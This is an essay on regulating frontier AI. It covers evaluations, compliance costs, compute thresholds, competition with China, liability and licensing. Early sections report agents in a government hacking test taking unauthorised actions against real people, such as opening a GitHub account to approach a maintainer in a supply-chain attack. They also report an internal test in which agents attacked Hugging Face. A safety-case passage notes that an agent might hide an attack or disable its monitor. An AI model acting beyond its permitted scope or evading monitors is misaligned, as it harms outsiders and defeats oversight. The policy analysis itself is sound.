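A test that has become too easy can still show that a model is dangerous. When a model solves every task, evaluators know it can do at least those tasks, though they cannot tell how much more it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this establishing a lower bound on the model's abilities. The paper also cautions that success in one setting may not carry over to another.

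### When the test causes the accident

In late July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own hacking evaluations took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI found such actions in ten of the evaluation's 122 runs, which tested several models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on the software-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but could not tell how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

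AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. But according to OpenAI, AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and AISI considers this a possible cause.

About 8% of the test runs led to action against outsiders. A law requiring many more tests of this kind could lead to more accidents. It would also give government evaluators more copies of dangerous models, or more access to them, which thieves might want.

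The danger of these tests is a reason to regulate how evaluators, including the developers themselves, run them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that no government had asked for. A law could require evaluators to isolate the test environment, monitor the agents and be able to stop them. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which made an escape less likely but the test less realistic. AISI announced other security changes in October and acknowledged more work remained.

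A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent accidents like these. Evaluators can test checkpoints earlier, but they then have to work with an unfinished model and repeat the tests later.

OpenAI acted on such an early test in August 2026. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the highest level of hacking capability in its safety policy. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. A law could require every developer to take the same step, since the step does not depend on a release date.

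### Staff and budgets

AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, according to The Indian Express. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

CAISI gets about $10 million a year. AISI's annual budget is nearly nine times as large, about $88 million at the exchange rate The Indian Express uses. The 30,000 runs in the earlier example would use half of CAISI's annual budget.

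That comparison understates American capacity, because the National Security Agency runs the classified tests under Trump's June order. The Great American AI Act would have raised CAISI's funding about tenfold for three years.

Computing is a small part of the cost of a test like Zero Energy. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000 in total. Most of the money goes to specialists, who spend months building a realistic network, checking it for mistakes and reviewing what the agents did. They could earn more at the companies whose models they test, so a larger budget alone may not be enough to hire them.

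A law could shift some of the work and cost of testing away from government. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for part of the cost of oversight, and the FRONTIER Act would have developers hire licensed verification organisations. Government staff could then concentrate on checking other people's tests and on risks that require classified knowledge to assess. But developers would be paying their own examiners, as in the Illinois audit.

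### What a law could require instead of a pass mark

The dispute over whether evaluation is mature enough partly depends on what a law asks a test to prove.

| What the law requires | Evidence the regulator needs | Can present tests supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous capability | A verified success under stated conditions | Yes, for many hacking tasks |
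| A set testing procedure | Records that the developer followed it | Yes |
| A safety case | Evidence for each step of the developer's argument | In part |
| Proof that catastrophic failure is rarer than a fixed limit | Many thousands of clean, realistic runs | No |

Zero Energy shows how much the wording matters. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature, and no human team was responding to attacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

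If a law let a regulator block models that could "reliably compromise well-defended networks", a developer could use all those points to challenge an order. It would have a much weaker case against a law that required extra safeguards for any model that took over a specified test network without human help. Haigh himself thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

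The law could also put the burden of uncertainty on developers by requiring precautions unless they can rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI held itself to this standard in August, when it acted because it could not rule one out. As models improve, fewer developers will be able to, and the precautions could become a standing requirement for nearly every frontier model. Opponents would reasonably object if the precautions were expensive and the danger remained unproven.

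A safety case goes further, offering what AISI describes as an organised argument that it is safe to train or use an AI system in a given setting. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive hacking capabilities. A developer whose model has solved Zero Energy could hardly use that argument. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards would stop people from misusing the model. AISI published an example of this kind of safety case in May 2025.

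Dividing the claim can make the testing easier. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks will end with an agent attacking an outside system without anyone stopping it. It could test two smaller claims:

The agent attempts an attack in fewer than 1% of tasks: 300 clean runs

The monitoring system misses fewer than 1% of attacks: 300 staged attacks, all caught

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

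The developer needs 600 runs instead of 30,000, although its confidence that both limits hold could be as low as about 90%. The argument also holds only if real attacks are no harder to catch than staged ones. A capable agent might hide its attack better than the developer's staff did, or disable the monitor first.

The regulator can see that assumption in the safety case and ask someone else to test it. AISI already has a team that tries to defeat the monitors frontier developers use internally. A single overall score would make the weak step harder to find.

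Safety cases leave two problems unsolved. The developer writes the argument and has an incentive to present it favourably, so the regulator needs staff who can find its flaws. Someone also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, which is a political judgement that tests can inform but not settle.

### What legal access would change

When the UK government founded the institute in 2023, it did not expect the science to be finished before anyone made rules. It wrote in the founding document that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it well, and that the institute's research would inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation. In August 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he would consider a law requiring tests before deployment if it helped keep the public safe, according to ITPro.

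Waiting for better tests slows their development, because evaluators improve their methods by using them on new models. Outside evaluators usually have little time and limited access to a model. With more of both, they could find capabilities they now miss and discard alarming results caused by faulty tests. A legal right of access would also let them study models that developers do not share before release, such as Mythos 5.1.

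Requiring developers to report near misses would also give evaluators more cases to turn into tests. AISI designed its supply-chain test around past incidents and found them valuable for assessing a model. But it warned that this method finds only failures resembling earlier ones, and called the search for new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

Compulsory access could make developers less helpful, because a company that expects a penalty may answer only the questions it has to. The separate regulator that the business committee proposed would reduce that risk, but it would still need AISI's findings to enforce the law, so developers might remain cautious about what they told AISI.

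## Can binding rules be enforced, and at what cost?

Evaluators can already supply the evidence that some legal duties require. Opponents of binding rules reply that such duties would cost too much, fail to achieve their purpose or be impossible to enforce.

### The lead over China

After the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Business groups had used a similar argument against state laws, telling Congress in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) that regulatory fragmentation threatened national security.

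The argument holds only if China is close behind, safety rules slow American developers enough to matter, and Chinese developers do not face similar burdens.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models depend on the tests used. CAISI (2026) ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private, which makes its estimate harder to skew by picking favourable tests or training on them. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

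CAISI also reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed this because an independent index showed the gap holding steady. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to 14. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reported that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so these findings conflict less than they seem. China is months behind, so the first premise is broadly right.

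A rule's effect on the American lead depends on whether it delays releases or research. If the lead is seven months, a law that held back every release for 30 days while research continued would shrink the lead in released models once, to six months. If a law slowed research by 10%, American developers would lose about 1.2 months every year, and a rival that kept up its pace would catch up in nearly six years.

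California's SB 53 imposes no waiting period, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while the law was in force. The law may still have slowed development, since the people who write safety reports could be doing other work. But nobody has shown that disclosure and incident reporting would cause months of delay.

The third premise is also weak. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* lists Chinese rules that have covered recommendation algorithms since 2022, synthetic voices and faces since early 2023, and public generative AI services since August 2023. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said testing requirements at first delayed some launches and drove some companies away from generative AI. Chinese developers have still stayed competitive.

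Newer Chinese policy covers loss of control. Rules issued in May 2026 require developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

However, China is a poor model for SB 53. Many of its rules control what citizens can read, and their effect on Chinese developers is hard to separate from that of the shortage of advanced chips. China's experience shows that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive, but not how much further ahead its companies would be without the rules.

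A larger lead might not settle the argument either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the race rules out regulation whether the lead is four months or 14. Qian also disputes the White House's comparison of electricity supplies in its AI Action Plan. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing.

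### What compliance costs

CCIA, the technology trade group, has attached the largest number to state AI laws. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. For 2035, the calculation runs like this:

AI's addition to the economy: 1.5% of $44 trillion = $660 billion

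Federal tax on that addition: 17.3% of $660 billion ≈ $114 billion

CCIA took the 1.5% from Penn Wharton, a research group that estimated what AI would add to the economy, not what state laws would take away. CCIA credits preemption with the whole gain, so its revenue figure is right only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws stand. Yet CCIA itself predicts only that adoption would "slow significantly". If state laws reduced the gain by a tenth, the extra revenue from preemption would be $56 billion, and if they reduced it by a hundredth, less than $6 billion.

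The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA multiplies a 15% productivity gain among workers who use AI by an assumed 20% rise in adoption, then applies the resulting 3% to $1.3 trillion of spending. It offers no evidence that preemption would raise adoption by 20%.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion. The estimates then changed because CCIA used different economic assumptions, not because of anything the states had done. A lower productivity figure reduced the procurement saving from $65 billion to $39 billion, and a different growth forecast raised the tax gain from $204 billion to $561 billion.

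Other estimates are closer to compliance costs but mostly concern different laws. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law covered automated decisions, not frontier models, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used four language models to estimate that a California bill, also on automated decisions, would cost a firm between $2 million and $6 million over ten years.

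*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, done before negotiators added the rules for frontier models. Neither figure is a useful guide for a model that cost €100 million to develop, where 17% would be €17 million, more than 40 times the €400,000 estimate.

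Measured compliance costs for frontier developers are hard to find, and the best official clue is an estimate of government costs. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed commission for frontier AI companies to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid from fees, assessments and penalties.

Differing state laws multiply these costs only when a company has to repeat the work. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, gave an example of conflicting laws at the December panel in Washington, which Keith reported. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. Frontier AI laws have so far converged. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how New York amended the RAISE Act to match California's law within months, and calls this the "Sacramento Effect".

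For now, the patchwork argument is stronger for a small company selling AI tools under dozens of unrelated state laws than for a frontier developer. That could change if states adopt incompatible audit standards.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Most frontier laws use training compute to decide which models to cover. The researcher Sara Hooker has called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that such thresholds could cover harmless systems and miss small dangerous ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

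The simplest problem is that training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, and better methods halve that every year. New models with the same capability would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 after one year and the EU's threshold of 10^25 after a little over four years.

Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computation when the model answers. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation).

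Computation after the main training run raises two issues. The first is post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI and Anthropic together devoted about 5% of their computing to post-training in early 2024 and would devote 55% to it by late 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California and New York already count computation used for fine-tuning and other modifications. More post-training therefore pushes a model further above the threshold.

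Inference, the computation a model uses to do a task, is a real gap, because the EU and American thresholds leave it out. Take the model with 100 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute from the earlier example. Suppose it succeeds at a hacking task in 3% of attempts, each 100 million tokens long. An attacker who can recognise success could run it 100 times:

Chance of at least one success, if attempts are independent: 1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

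Compute: 100 × 10^8 tokens × 2 × 10^11 operations = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

The extra computation is about one six-thousandth of what the developer used for training, yet it makes a model that was unreliable at hacking fairly reliable at it. No change in the training threshold would reflect that difference.

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that any fixed threshold would soon become outdated, but still favours basing thresholds on compute because regulators can measure it objectively and intervene early. It recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can.

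Heim and Koessler propose using the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, so it would not have to identify dangerous models by itself, as the objection assumes. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold, but SB 53 has no such provision, and the FRONTIER Act would not let officials lower its threshold.

### Large developers and their smaller rivals

Sacks and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson have warned that large developers might use safety rules to keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A yearly cost of $5 million would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but only 0.025% from one earning $20 billion. Small firms also tend to lack the legal expertise to work out what the AI Act requires, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026).

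A fixed compliance cost protects the largest companies only if their smaller competitors pay it too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The companies most at risk are those that have just passed that threshold and compete with much larger ones. A higher threshold would protect them but would let a greater number of capable developers avoid scrutiny.

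Large developers' support for regulation could still be self-interested, so it matters which rules they ask for. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Licensing could be a serious barrier to newcomers, who would have to satisfy a regulator before earning anything from their models. A disclosure law that exempts most newcomers doesn't protect the largest companies from competition in this way.

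Capture can also make the rules too weak. Outside assessors depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that this may pressure them to avoid unwelcome findings. Other industries partly reduce that pressure through mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight. This is a reason to make access a legal right, since assessors could then criticise the current model with less risk of losing access to the next.

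### American companies and published models

European governments cannot easily supervise a laboratory in San Francisco, but they can set conditions for selling in Europe. Whether a law reaches foreign companies depends partly on how legislators write it. The EU's AI Act is not limited to companies based in the EU. In March 2026, however, a British minister told the House of Lords that proposed offences for supplying dangerous chatbots would apply only to companies based in the UK, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*.

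The main danger is that companies will withhold their products. Smith argues that Britain needs rapid access to foreign models because it has no domestic developer of general-purpose models. Meta has already declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It found 68 cases of delay or non-release in the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Most of those 56 involved data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data. Meta withheld or delayed about 26% of its releases in the EU, compared with an average of 11% across the four companies.

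GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays, and in the first five months of 2026 every publicly released model reached both markets without delay. These findings are encouraging for the EU, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data. The Commission could not yet enforce those duties, so the first large fine or recall will be a harder test.

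A company normally has a reason to stay in a market if compliance costs less than the profit it would lose by leaving. Trade retaliation complicates that comparison. Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, so a fine on an American AI developer could end up costing European steel or car exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The EU can withstand more of this pressure than Britain because it has a larger market to bargain with.

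However, avoiding regulation would not guarantee Europe access to AI models. In June, American national security restrictions cut off access to two Anthropic models. GovAI thinks such restrictions may now be a greater barrier to European access than European safety rules.

The objection is much stronger for open-weight models. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

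A law that controlled only closed models might therefore delay the spread of a capability by a few months. The delay would be useful if banks and hospitals repaired their software in the meantime, but much less useful against a danger with no quick defence.

Market access gives Europe some influence over models that companies have not yet published. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, describes one scenario in which Europe uses trade leverage and its large market to shape how open-weight developers release their models. A developer that wants European customers might test a model before publishing its weights. But a developer uninterested in the European market could publish without testing, and European users could still download the weights.

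China could restrict some model releases itself. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on the core technology of models that meet conditions such as having at least 2 trillion parameters and using "important data" in training. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the controls would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and that open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must already register covered exports while officials finish the list. These measures may give China more information about exports without preventing the export of many open models.

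Restrictions on open models also hinder defenders. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

Trump and Ferguson prefer to enforce laws that already exist. If a developer's carelessness injures someone, the victim can sue, and the prospect of paying damages should make the developer more careful. This approach doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which tests every company should run.

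CCIA warns in its analysis that the risk of lawsuits in one state could "freeze an entire category of AI tools". This is a complaint about liability, but it also suggests that liability affects how companies behave. For ordinary injuries, such as a faulty tool that loses a customer's money, the threat of lawsuits may be enough.

Liability works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer has assets of $100 billion:

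Expected damage to society: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Most the developer can expect to pay: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million would be well worth the money to society, but a developer concerned only with its own liability would not buy it. Insurance could narrow this gap in incentives if insurers inspected developers and offered enough coverage, though they may refuse to insure a risk they cannot estimate.

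Victims also need evidence. If someone steals a model and uses it in an attack, the victims would have to identify the model, show that poor security made the theft possible, and prove that this caused their loss. Incident reports and audit records would help, so binding rules that require them could make lawsuits more effective. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends combining new regulation with a statutory duty to prevent harm, stronger individual rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

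### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument against drastic regulation. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, so a normal technology could still transform the economy. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods, and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work, especially where mistakes can kill people, and that society would therefore have time to adapt.

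Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, including licensing and restrictions on open models. They think such policies are difficult to enforce and make society depend on a few companies whose failures could affect everyone. They prefer building resilience, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. They also want governments to gather better evidence about risks, so their position is compatible with transparency rules and incident reporting.

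In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their employers' approval. They also expected AI systems to speed up AI research, which could produce far more capable systems before institutions had adapted to the current ones.

The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected partners first was a resilience measure, and Trump's June order took the same approach. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. The larger disagreement depends on whether AI keeps taking over AI research. If progress accelerates as AISI's directors fear, governments could lose the time that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to have.

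### Companies as judges of their own limits

SB 53 and the EU's code of practice let developers write their own safety policies and largely set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders should assess them publicly, because regulators could then see whether the policies meet legal requirements and where the law needs to go further.

Competition can weaken a policy even when a company means to keep its word. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement and its own judgement that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

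GovAI researchers raised concerns about policies that let companies lower their safeguards in response to competitors' releases. Suppose two developers have such a policy. If one releases a model with slightly weaker safeguards, the other can match it, and the first can then cite its rival when it weakens its safeguards again. Both could do this while following their published policies. A legal minimum would set a known limit on how far their safeguards could fall.

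Voluntary arrangements have a mixed record, and one that produces good decisions for years can still fail on the model that matters most. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August because it could not rule out a critical hacking capability, though no American law required it to. But Anthropic left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, and AISI could not require Anthropic to include it.

A company can rewrite its policy without anyone else's consent. Legislators also weaken rules, as New York did when it amended the RAISE Act, but they have to publish the change and vote on it.

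### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors

Advocates of licensing often point out that other dangerous industries need permission before they sell or operate anything, but frontier models differ from those industries' products in ways that matter to a regulator.

| Industry | What the regulator approves | What makes approval workable | Difference from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | An aircraft design, before it carries passengers | Engineers understand how most parts fail | Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its parts |
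| Medicines | Trials on people, then sale for stated uses | Trials measure defined benefits and side effects | A general-purpose model has no single use or group of users |
| Nuclear power | Construction and operation of a reactor | Reactors are few, large and fixed in place | Anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model |

Under American aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test that directly, because one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts and check that one fault will not disable both a part and its backup. A safety case for a frontier model uses the same kind of reasoning, but without decades of data on how the parts fail or good evidence that they fail independently.

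Developers also release new AI models every few months, whereas an airliner may stay in production for decades. If a review took a year, many models would be obsolete before anyone could use them, but a very short review might miss dangers.

Licensing can also fail when a regulator depends too heavily on the company it supervises. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator with few specialists would be similarly tempted to rely on developers.

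Some parts of these systems would be easier to apply to AI than a full licence. Drug companies in the United States need permission before they first test a new medicine on people, so the law covers dangerous experiments as well as finished products. A similar rule could require developers to contain an AI agent before testing its ability to attack computers. Airlines have to report serious accidents, which independent investigators then examine. Frontier developers could face the same requirement even before anyone agrees on how safe a model must be.
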